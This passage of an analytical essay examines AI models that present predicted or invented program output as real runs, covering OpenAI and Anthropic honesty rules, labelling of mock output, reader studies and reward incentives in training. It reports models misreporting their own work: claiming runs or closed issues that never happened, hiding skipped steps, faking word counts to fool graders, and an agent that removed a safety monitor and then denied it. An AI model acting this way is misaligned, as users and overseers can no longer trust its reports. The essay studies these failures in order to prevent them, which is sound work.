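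Implying that code was run is still different from saying so. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers can withdraw what they merely imply without contradicting themselves. A model can write "Output: [1, 2, 3]" and then add "I worked this out by hand," but it would contradict itself if it wrote "I ran the script" and then "I did not run the script." On most definitions, a model that ran nothing may be lying if it writes "I ran the script," but is at worst misleading if it only shows an output block.

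This probably does not make the block more acceptable. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor knows that the son has just been killed, but says truthfully that he was happy and healthy yesterday. Saul argues that misleading someone like this is generally no better than lying to them. A coding agent does much the same when it says it "compiled" 221 files to a user who will assume it read them.

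### OpenAI's rules

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says that, by default, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties by making intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also prohibits white lies.

A model should also be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, particularly anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential." If a user asks a model to run code and it predicts the output instead without saying so, it breaks this rule even if it didn't mean to deceive, because most users would consider the difference consequential. If a model can't carry out an instruction, it should say so, then do what it can of the rest or decline.

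Only explicit instructions override the rule against lying. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred not to reveal that it is built on GPT-4, and OpenAI rates an evasive "I'm not sure" as compliant. By the same logic, a developer could presumably instruct a model to hide that no code ran. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

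Context can't override the rule implicitly. In the tasks described earlier, agents had to pick one answer from a list and hid that they couldn't read the file. A required format restricts how the model may answer, but it isn't an instruction to lie. The separate rule on expressing uncertainty is weaker, and context alone can override it. A user who writes "just give me the output, no commentary" may therefore get a prediction without a caveat, but hasn't authorised the model to claim it ran the code.

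The rule stops applying when a user asks for satire. If a user requests made-up government statistics for a satirical article, OpenAI counts an answer that invents an unemployment rate of 2.3% as compliant. It explains, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". This test depends on what the user expects rather than on whether the number has a label.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The title fits a chatbot that says it ran code on a service with no code tool, a case the 2025 duty to be forthright already covered.

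OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published that October, announced that the company had reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. User-level rules, which included the 2025 rule against lying, can still be overridden only by explicit instructions.

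These documents describe how models should behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* calls the Spec a target rather than a claim that models already follow it perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models followed the Spec on 596 short text prompts. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts leave out agentic work, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurately models report their tool use. A week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

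### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses a distinction close to Searle's. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude claims in its own voice that something is true, but not to performative assertions, which both sides understand don't directly express Claude's own views. Brainstorming, writing a persuasive essay on request and playing a role the user has set up are all performative.

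An assertion is performative only if both sides know it is, so a table of illustrative timings doesn't qualify if only Claude knows they are illustrative. The constitution also rules out false impressions that Claude creates with technically true statements or selective emphasis, so it covers an output block that misleadingly suggests code was run as well as an outright claim to have run it. It lists being honest about what one did and didn't do among the habits of a good professional.

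Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies. Although honesty isn't one of the constitution's absolute constraints, Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. But the rules mainly forbid trying to create a false impression, so they leave open how to judge a model that creates one unintentionally.

### Fabrication in research

US federal research misconduct policy defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them." The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity adds that the researcher records them "as if they were real," which excludes a table labelled as sample data. Such a table would not be misconduct under the US policy either, because a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice.

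Neither definition makes an exception for made-up results that happen to be right. A chemist who skips an experiment and reports the value that theory predicts as a measurement has fabricated that measurement, even if a later experiment gives exactly the same value. The same is true of a model that correctly predicts the output of code and reports it as the result of a run.

The US policy also requires misconduct to be intentional, knowing or reckless, and it excludes honest error. A 2024 US Public Health Service rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. This matters for papers written with AI because institutions investigate people, not models. A scientist who submits an agent's paper without tracing its numbers didn't invent them, but given the studies in the previous section, the scientist would find it hard to claim that the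 risk was unknown.

### Lie, error or indifference

People disagree about what to call a model's false claim to have run code. It could be a lie, if the model represents the claim as false and makes it anyway, or it could be a mistake. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT's false statements are bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with no concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. On their account, ChatGPT isn't designed to track the truth at all, so its false statements are neither lies nor failed attempts to describe the world.

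That description fits a model with no tools that writes plausible output because such output usually follows code. It fits current agents less well, because the conversation they are working from often includes a record of what happened in a run. The agent that gave a user a drug dose after its own search found none had the correct information in its conversation, but that alone doesn't prove it used the information when it wrote the answer.

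A model can also be honestly mistaken about its own actions. OpenAI explains in the 2025 Spec that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, so a model may no longer be able to see whether it ran a test. The excuses o3 made about its prime number may have had a similar cause. In these cases the honest answer is that the model doesn't know.

The disagreement is about whether the model contains a representation of what happened that contradicts its statement. Written reasoning is only partial evidence of such a representation, which is a good reason to define deception without reference to intent, as Guo and colleagues did.

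### Three standards

These sources suggest three different standards for mock output, each with something to recommend it.

Under a *label rule*, any output block implies that the code was run unless the answer says otherwise. A program can enforce this rule by looking for an output block and then for either a label or a matching tool result, so nobody has to guess what a user expected or what information a model had. The rule also puts the burden on the model, which can add a label in a few words, while the reader might have to set up a computer to check the output.

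A *reasonable-reader rule* requires more judgment. Under this rule, an answer is dishonest if a reasonable person in the user's position would conclude that code was run when it wasn't. People ordinarily judge advertisements and financial statements this way, and the rule focuses on the reader's false conclusion because that is what lets a bug through. It also covers cases a label rule would miss, such as a true but misleading statement about compiling files, or a label the reader is unlikely to see. But readers differ, and without an experiment on what they infer from unlabelled output, anyone applying the rule has to guess.

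A *known-falsehood rule* assigns blame only when a model internally represents its claim as false. Ordinary morality treats liars and mistaken people differently, and so do the research rules. The distinction also helps developers, because a model that has lost track of what it ran needs a better record, which won't help a model that contradicts the record it has. However, outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. The rule also favours careless models, since one that never checks whether it ran anything will rarely represent its claim as false. Extending the rule to cover recklessness, as the US policy does, closes much of this gap.

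The standards give different verdicts on three cases.

| Case | Label rule | Reasonable-reader rule | Known-falsehood rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction, no label | Violation | Depends on what the user asked | Violation only if the model implies a run that it knows didn't happen |
| Terminal role-play the user requested | Violation, unless the request counts as a label | No violation | No violation |
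| Labelled fake data that the user will pass on | No violation | No violation towards the user | No violation |

### A correct prediction without a label

A user pastes in the insertion sort and asks what it returns for [3, 1, 2]. The model replies only "Output: [1, 2, 3]". The label rule counts this as a violation, which seems excessive because the user wanted the answer and got the right one.

OpenAI took a more lenient view of a similar case in the 2025 Spec, in which a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello". A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a text, and people normally get one by running a tool. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model can remember it. OpenAI rated the correct hash with no explanation as compliant, and rated the same hash introduced with "If I remember correctly" as having minor issues. For the word "gremlin",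 whose hash a model is unlikely to have memorised, the compliant answer recommends a tool. The August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering, and these examples may have been part of that guidance.

The hash examples are about confidence, however, and the user asked only for a value. If the user had written "run this and tell me what you get", an unexplained [1, 2, 3] would imply that the model had run the code. The reasonable-reader rule rightly treats the two requests differently, because only the second user may be counting on the run to expose a bug. The known-falsehood rule might excuse the model in both conversations if it produced the block out of habit, without representing whether it had run the code, which may be fair to the model but doesn't help the user.

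### A role-play the user asked for

When someone tells ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, as people did in 2022, a strict label rule requires a disclaimer beside each reply. The disclaimers would spoil the exercise and tell the user nothing new, so a sensible version of the rule would accept the user's request as the label. Both companies' rules permit the role-play because the user set it up and doesn't expect the replies to be real.

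This permission can end partway through a conversation. Suppose the user stops playing and asks, "How much disk space do I actually have?" The question is sincere, so the model should drop the role instead of giving a made-up figure in the usual terminal format. A label at the top of the conversation marking the output as invented would not be enough, because the user now expects a real answer.

The reasonable-reader rule handles these two cases best. It also matches the definition of a fabricated result used here, which depends on how an answer presents its output. The label rule is still a good default for software that can't judge context, and for output such as timings, where an unlabeled number nearly always implies that the code was run. The known-falsehood rule is more useful for explaining why a model made a false claim than for deciding whether the claim was acceptable.

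### Invented data for someone else

All three rules apply to what the model tells the user, so they can leave out people who read the output later. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a 2026 test of 13 models that illustrates this gap. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg of Cornell University wanted to know how easily people could get models to produce articles for arXiv, the public repository of research papers that Ginsparg founded.

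The test used five classes of request, from innocent curiosity (someone with a theory of gravity asked where ordinary people could post such ideas) to deliberate fraud (someone wanted to submit bad papers under a competitor's name). One request was for a machine-learning paper with made-up benchmark results. Grok-4 had resisted some of the prompts, but in one instance it answered this one by drafting an example paper, which it called "completely fictional", with fake benchmark data.

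Grok-4's reply satisfies the label rule and misleads nobody in the conversation, because the user asked for invented numbers and knows they aren't real. But the user can delete the one-sentence label and submit the rest, and the reviewers will see what look like real measurements.

The request resembles the one for satirical statistics because the model invents numbers in both, but readers of a machine-learning paper, unlike readers of satire, don't expect invented numbers. A fake paper can also have innocent uses, such as teaching students to spot bad evidence, so a model has to judge from the rest of the conversation what the user is likely to do with it.

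GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once, but in longer exchanges, with follow-ups as simple as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some of the requests. Claude models resisted best, while Grok models and early GPT models did worst. An AI judge decided how much each model had helped, and it counted information a user could act on as well as finished papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, did most of the work of designing and running the test, which is a reason for some caution about Claude's lead.

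In a similar test with a narrower criterion, Anthropic measured how often a model produced content that someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and Grok-3 more than 30%.

Rules about a model's own honesty don't settle whether it should write such a paper. Anthropic's constitution treats helping other people deceive under its rules on avoiding harm. OpenAI's 2025 rule against misleading third parties comes closer to covering this case, but Grok-4 never addressed the reviewers. Under either research definition, the user who submits the paper commits the fabrication. A model that could predict this has helped with the fabrication, even if everything it told the user was true.

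## How to label an example so it is not taken for a run

A label like the one on Grok-4's fake paper can also disappear by accident, as when someone copies a table without the line above it. How well a label works therefore depends on its wording, its position, how much of the answer it covers, and whether it stays attached when someone copies the output.

### Wording, position and scope

"Sample output" is a poor label because it can also mean an excerpt from real output. "Simulated results" is worse, since a simulation is a program that someone runs. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who pasted in a data table and asked for correlations. The model wrote a script, added "The output of this code would be", and listed the values. "Would be" suggests that nothing ran, but a hurried reader could easily miss it.

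A clearer label is "Example values, not run". A label can also distinguish predicted output ("Not run; I worked this out from the code") from invented output ("Not run; I made these numbers up").

Even "not run" can confuse people. In help pages for R, a programming language for statistics, an example marked not to be run appears between the lines "## Not run:" and "## End(Not run)", as in the sample page *test-dont*. Hudik (2017), in *R CMD check and strange ## Not run strings*, warned that most readers would find this confusing. He later added that three days earlier he had wondered whether the line was a comment or some kind of command. Boshnakov, replying in the same discussion, suggested adding a note on why the example isn't run. A model could do the same by writing "Not run, because I can't reach your database", so the user also knows how to get real values.

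R's markers have the advantage of sitting inside the text people copy. They begin with the comment symbol, so the pasted code still works. A label in the sentence above a block is easier to read, but people are more likely to leave it out when they copy the block.

One label can cover a whole answer if none of it came from a run. If the answer mixes real and mock output, a general label like "some figures are illustrative" leaves the reader to guess which ones, so each mock block needs its own label.

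Research on labels for AI-made images suggests that a label's design matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a comparison of ten label designs. All ten led people to believe that AI had made or edited the image, but people trusted some designs more than others.

### One benchmark table, written three ways

Suppose a user wants to know how much an index would speed up a database query that fetches a customer's orders. An index is a lookup structure that saves the database from reading every row. The model can't reach the database, so it drafts a table of made-up times to show what a benchmark report would look like.

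The model could put a label above the table:

Example values, not run:

| Query | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Without index | 840 ms | 1,310 ms |
| With index | 12 ms | 31 ms |

Someone preparing a slide will probably copy the table without the model's label above it. The invented times will then look like measurements on the slide, and the presenter may have forgotten that they were invented.

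The model could instead put the label in the column headings:

| Query | Median time (made up, not run) | Longest time (made up, not run) |
|---|---|---|
| Without index | 840 ms | 1,310 ms |
| With index | 12 ms | 31 ms |

A presenter who pastes the whole table into a slide keeps this label, but loses it by shortening the headings to fit or by dividing 840 by 12 and writing "70 times faster".

The model could also leave out the numbers:

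| Query | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Without index | XX ms | XX ms |
| With index | XX ms | XX ms |

Nobody can quote a speed-up from this table. On a slide it looks unfinished, which is a useful reminder to run the benchmark. But a developer can't use it to test the code that draws the chart, or to see that one bar might be hard to see beside a much taller one. Values such as 111 ms and 222 ms would work in the code and look artificial together, but a reader who saw only one of them might take it for a measurement.

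Placeholders are the safest choice when the user needs only the layout. When the user needs numbers to work with, labelled headings are safer than a label above the table.

### Conventions from computing

Programmers have dealt with similar problems. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) sets aside internet names ending in ".example" for documentation and ".invalid" for names that should be obviously invalid at a glance. It also lists example.com as a reserved address. Eastlake and Panitz were worried that people would run code written only as an illustration. Using a reserved address keeps such code from contacting a stranger's website, as it might with an ordinary address.

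The marker is part of the address, so anyone who copies the address copies the marker too. No range of times is reserved for examples, so 12 ms could always be a real measurement. "XX ms" is the closest equivalent, but it works only for readers who recognise a placeholder. The ChatGPT user who kept asking for the contents of "path/to/log/file" apparently didn't realise that the path was a placeholder.

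Documentation tests instead run the examples. Python's *doctest* describes a tool that searches for text that looks like an interactive session, runs the code, and checks that the results match the text exactly. Rust's *Documentation tests* describes a similar tool. An older edition of the guide explains that authors can exempt an example by marking it "no_run", which makes the tool compile the code without running it, or "ignore", which makes the tool skip it. R's package checker also runs examples by default, according to R-bloggers' *Code examples in the R package manuals*.

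In all three languages, the standard tools run examples unless the author exempts them, so readers have some reason to trust an example without a label. A chat answer can look the same as this documentation even though no tool has checked it. An exact-match test also couldn't check the query times, because they change from run to run.

Software adds some notices automatically, so the author doesn't have to write them. For example, a test file for Rust's documentation tool includes the notice "This example is not tested on wasm" (wasm is a format for running programs in web browsers), which the tool adds to the page. Notebook software similarly fills in the output cells itself.

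### Who can write "run"

It is useful for a model to label an example "not run" itself. If it puts this label on real output by mistake, the reader may trust the output too little or run the code again, but won't accept a false result.

The label "run" is different. A model that invents a table of query times can just as easily write "run" above it. The value of the label as evidence depends on the ratio

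P(label | run) / P(label | no run),

which compares how often the label appears on real output with how often it appears on mock output. If a model writes "run" above every block, the ratio is 1 and the label is worthless. If the harness adds the label only after it has run the code, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero and the label is strong evidence. This is also a limit of the status line that helped agents report failed tools: "FAILED" is useful, but "OK" is only the model's word.

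TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie* describes a problem that arose in long coding sessions when a company relied on markers that its model could write. Its author, Avi Cavale, founded Quarterback, which makes an AI development platform.

1. To save space, the system replaced completed steps with summaries, which often described an action without keeping the record of the tool call.
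2. The model began to report actions it hadn't taken. It would claim to have closed issue #377, for example, when the issue was still open and it had called no tool.
3. The developers added a line of text to each summary, listing the tools the model had called.
4. After seeing many of these lines, the model began to write them itself without calling the tools.
5. The system summarised those false reports too, which gave the model more examples to copy.

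The company didn't retrain the model, which was continuing a pattern in its conversation. In short or fresh sessions, it called the tools correctly. The markers made the false reports more convincing but may not have made them more common, since the reports had started before the developers added the markers and Cavale gives no figures.

Cavale's solution was to keep evidence of tool calls in a separate channel that the model can't write to, and to preserve that evidence when shortening the history. The interface should likewise display real output in its own panel, because a green tick inside an answer is only text that a model can type. If someone copies the panel into a slide, the slide would need a link to the execution record, preferably a signed one, because anyone can draw a similar panel.

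The interface can also show what an assistant can't do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest icons or a standard list of features, and argue that showing which commonly expected features are missing may matter more. A permanent notice such as "This assistant cannot run code" would have been true in every conversation they studied, whatever claims appeared in the model's answers.

### Whether readers act on labels

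There is no experiment on mock program output, so the evidence on labels comes from other kinds of content. In the closest experiment, *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people, mostly researchers and engineers, to question an AI persona, a fictional character based on survey data. The data had no answer to one of the questions, and users were supposed to record "No answer" for it. The persona either stated that it had no data, gave a plausible answer anyway, or did both. The paper's counts imply these results.

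| The persona's reply | Users who recorded a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Only a statement that there was no data | 1 of 25 |
| The statement and a plausible answer | 5 of 14 |
| Only a plausible answer | 11 of 14 |

The statement seems to have helped a lot, but a plausible answer beside it still misled about a third of users. This favours "XX ms" over labelled numbers, because a placeholder gives the reader nothing plausible to use. But the groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign the replies at random, so replies that included the statement may have been less convincing in other ways.

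General warnings do much worse. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses. Each student chose one, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when they saw the warning and 15.3% when they didn't. The students already gave the advice little weight, so the warning could not reduce its influence much.

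Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed such studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where an AI system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested it. A label on one table is even more specific, which is a reason to expect it to work better than a standard warning at the bottom of the screen.

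Labels that identify text as AI-written have had mixed results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw a label saying whether an AI or a person wrote the message believed the label. The labels had no significant effect on their views of the policies in the messages, their judgments of accuracy or their willingness to share. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels did lower perceived accuracy, but had little effect on other outcomes. Both studies are only loosely analogous to labeling an illustrative example. An argument for a policy can be good whoever wrote it, but an invented query time is worthless as evidence, so readers have more reason to discount the query time.

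People might also stop noticing a label they see every day. There seems to be no direct study of this with AI labels. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites research in which disclaimers often had no effect on experienced AI users, but these users may differ from beginners in other ways.

People can notice a label and later forget it. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues repeatedly told older adults that certain consumer claims were false. The repetition helped them remember this at first, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claims as true. The claims had become familiar, while the memory of where they came from had faded. A reader could remember "12 milliseconds" and forget the heading that labelled it an example. This too is an analogy, and the effect was strongest in older people.

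### When only some output has a label

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Some participants saw no stamps, while others saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines.

| Headline | Would share, no stamps used | Would share, "FALSE" stamps used |
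|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps made people less willing to share the false headlines that had them but more willing to share the false headlines that didn't, even though the instructions explained that unchecked headlines would have no stamp. Counting stamped and unstamped headlines together, participants would have shared about 21% of the false ones, down from 29.8%, so the stamps still helped overall.

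A simple calculation shows how the same effect could arise with mock output. Suppose a share *p* of the output blocks a reader sees come from real runs, and models label a share *q* of the mock ones. The chance that an unlabelled block is real is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

If half the blocks are real and models label 80% of the mock ones, the chance that an unlabelled block is real is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. If models labelled none, it would be 50%. Readers are right to trust unlabelled blocks more when models label most mock ones, but they will also be more likely to believe the mock blocks that models leave unlabelled. A reader who assumes that models label every mock block will believe all the unlabelled ones.

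Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect by also stamping three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE". People could then see that a headline without a stamp was unchecked, and they became slightly less willing to share it than when there were no stamps. Similarly, the harness could mark the output of every real run. Readers would then have no reason to take a block for a real run just because it lacks a "not run" label.

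Headlines differ from program output because people often have their own views on whether a headline is true. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result with images. Labelling AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones. A "not run" label could likewise lead readers to dismiss a sound prediction.

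### Clutter

It is reasonable to label only the values a reader could act on. Someone might spend money because of a query time, or release software because of a line reading "all tests passed", but it matters little whether a computer produced the sorted list [1, 2, 3]. If every example were labeled, an answer that teaches a beginner ten Python functions could have ten labels, and the reader might skip them all.

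Labelling only some of the output makes the rest more believable. This does little harm if the unlabelled output is short and easy to check, but the model can misjudge which values matter, and a table it leaves unlabelled may end up on a slide. It should therefore label timings, test results and the contents of files it hasn't read, even when they look unimportant. In a table, a few words in a heading are enough.

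## How training rewards or discourages invented results

Labels help once a model has written mock output. Developers can also train models not to present it as real, but training can instead encourage fabrication, because a grader that can't tell a fabricated result from a real one may reward the fabricated one.

### When an invented result pays

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a program or another model. With an *outcome-based reward*, the grader scores only the final answer, regardless of how the model reached it.

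Suppose a training task asks a model to run a script and report the timings, but the code tool is broken. The model can invent timings or write "I could not run this." A grader that sees only the answer accepts invented timings 60% of the time, giving a reward of 1 when it accepts them and 0 when it doesn't. It gives the admission 0.2. Inventing timings therefore earns an average of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the admission, so training makes invention more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't know about the grader or intend to deceive anyone.

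Now suppose the developer adds a check of the execution record that catches 80% of inventions and gives them no reward. Invention then earns 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average, which is less than honesty earns. With these rewards, honesty earns more whenever the check catches more than two-thirds of inventions.

This calculation assumes that the check catches convincing inventions as often as clumsy ones. Out of 100 inventions, the grader would have rejected 40 even without the check. A check that catches those 40 and 40 of the other 60 still catches 80%, but the remaining 20 earn the full reward. Invention then earns an average reward of 0.2, the same as honesty. The calculation also assumes that the check never flags an honest answer, that a caught invention earns zero rather than a penalty, and that the model sometimes admits failure during training, since training can't reward an admission that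 never occurs.

A developer could instead raise the reward for admitting failure above 0.6, but this would encourage the model to give up on tasks it can do. A model with a 50% chance of success would earn 0.5 on average by trying, but more than 0.6 by falsely saying that it couldn't do the task. If admitting failure earned 0.2, giving up would earn more than trying only when the chance of success was below 20%.

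### Signs that models learn this

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models can learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It gives o3 as an example of a model that made false claims about its actions, as Transluce had also found.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's honesty depends on what it thinks a grader wants. They used versions of a model saved at different points in an o3 training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

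Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could keep its promise, and usually did when it believed honesty would score well. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test closer to inventing results, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

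Højmark and colleagues tested whether a late version of the model just absorbed the documents better or obeyed everyone more. They gave it harmless choices of coding style on which different authorities disagreed. The model increasingly followed the grader as training went on, but its choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made it more sensitive to graders in particular. The experiment doesn't show how often the released o3 invented results for this reason, since that model had further training.

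Evidence from everyday use is less controlled. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes long, difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one, Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts, typically the harder ones where it was more likely to fail, and didn't mention this in its report. When asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

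Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. A grader that notices a failed step but overlooks a missing one would reward this behaviour. The explanation fits the calculation above, but it is a guess about training that Greenblatt didn't observe. The tasks were also unusually hard, and Greenblatt expects closely supervised, ordinary programming to go better.

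### Training on tasks that cannot be done

The most direct remedy is to give a model impossible tasks and reward it for admitting that it can't do them. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, in three settings where earlier models had often been deceptive:

- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes
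- requests that lacked something essential, such as a question about an image with no image attached

OpenAI then compared the new model with o3 on similar tests.

| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much this training contributed. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions. GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%.

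OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' private reasoning for deception in a large sample of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a nearly finished version of GPT-5 Thinking. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. Deception here includes minor faults as well as invented results, but the drop suggests that the improvement extended to ordinary conversations.

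Other tests found gaps in GPT-5's honesty. In the study by Guo and colleagues, it usually didn't mention that a download had failed. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature. It made up a "backup refrigerator" and a temperature for it. o3 was almost always honest on that test, but it was more deceptive on others.

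Later models have not improved steadily either, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did worse than GPT-6 Astra at mentioning obstacles in two tests.

### Grading with the execution record

Broken-tool training works because the developer knows in advance that the tool will fail. In ordinary tasks, a grader needs the execution record to tell whether the model did what it reported.

No published study seems to compare models trained with and without such a grader. OverclaimBench comes close, but Smyth and colleagues used it to measure models, not to train them. Its AI judge sees only the agent's report and a list of touched files that a program extracted from the record. A report that confidently claims thoroughness therefore can't change the facts the judge checks it against. This is an advantage over the AI reviewers in Greenblatt's projects. Agents' write-ups sometimes convinced those reviewers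 that the work was complete, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

Detectors may already be accurate enough for honesty to earn more reward than invention. FaithDetector, described earlier, found 87% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports. If it caught the same share of invented timings, convincing or not, invention would earn about 0.08. But a detector that is accurate on existing reports may become less accurate once training starts to favour the false claims it misses.

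The choice of what to punish also matters. Two models from OverclaimBench, each with 100 runs, illustrate this.

| What the agent did | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 18 | 39 |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 20 | 25 |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 54 | 0 |
| Left files untouched and claimed full coverage | 8 | 36 |

A grader that punished only false claims would score Grok 4.6 higher than Claude, because Grok made 8 false claims and Claude made 36. But when reports that fail to mention gaps in the work are also counted as misleading, Grok had 62 misleading reports and Claude had 36. Training against false claims alone could therefore teach a model to say less about what it did. To avoid this, the grader has to reward reports that state what the agent left undone.

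### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, about whether its answer had done what it should. The method does not change how the main answer is graded. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
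2. A system message asks the model for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
4. A second grader scores only the confession, for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

If a model invents timings for a script it never ran and then confesses, it keeps the reward for the timings and earns another for the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this can favour honesty even when both graders are easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader earns more reward on average. If the model also has a 50% chance of getting away with a confession that hides the trick, an honest confession earns more on average when the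 grader accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can point to what it did. For invented timings, it would only have to write that it never ran the script.

In one test, OpenAI trained a model with a deliberately weak grader. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the false count often convinced the grader. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate as training went on, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

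Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its misbehaviour.

The habit of confessing carried over to some extent to tests that differed from the training tasks. In a follow-up with a newer version of the training, Barak and colleagues found that in most tests the model got better at naming the bad behaviour as a failure when it confessed. It seemed to get worse at this in a test of whether models deliberately underperform. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a threshold in the task.

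Most missed confessions came from real confusion. A model can't confess reliably if it has lost track of whether it ran a test. A confession also covers only the questions in its format, so it can miss problems those questions don't address.

The main limitation is that confessions don't stop the model from inventing results. Invented timings still earn a reward of 0.6, and the user still sees them without a warning unless the developer displays the confession or acts on it. If the developer used confessions to lower the reward for the answer, the model would lose its main incentive to confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on relatively little data.

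### Training on honesty in general

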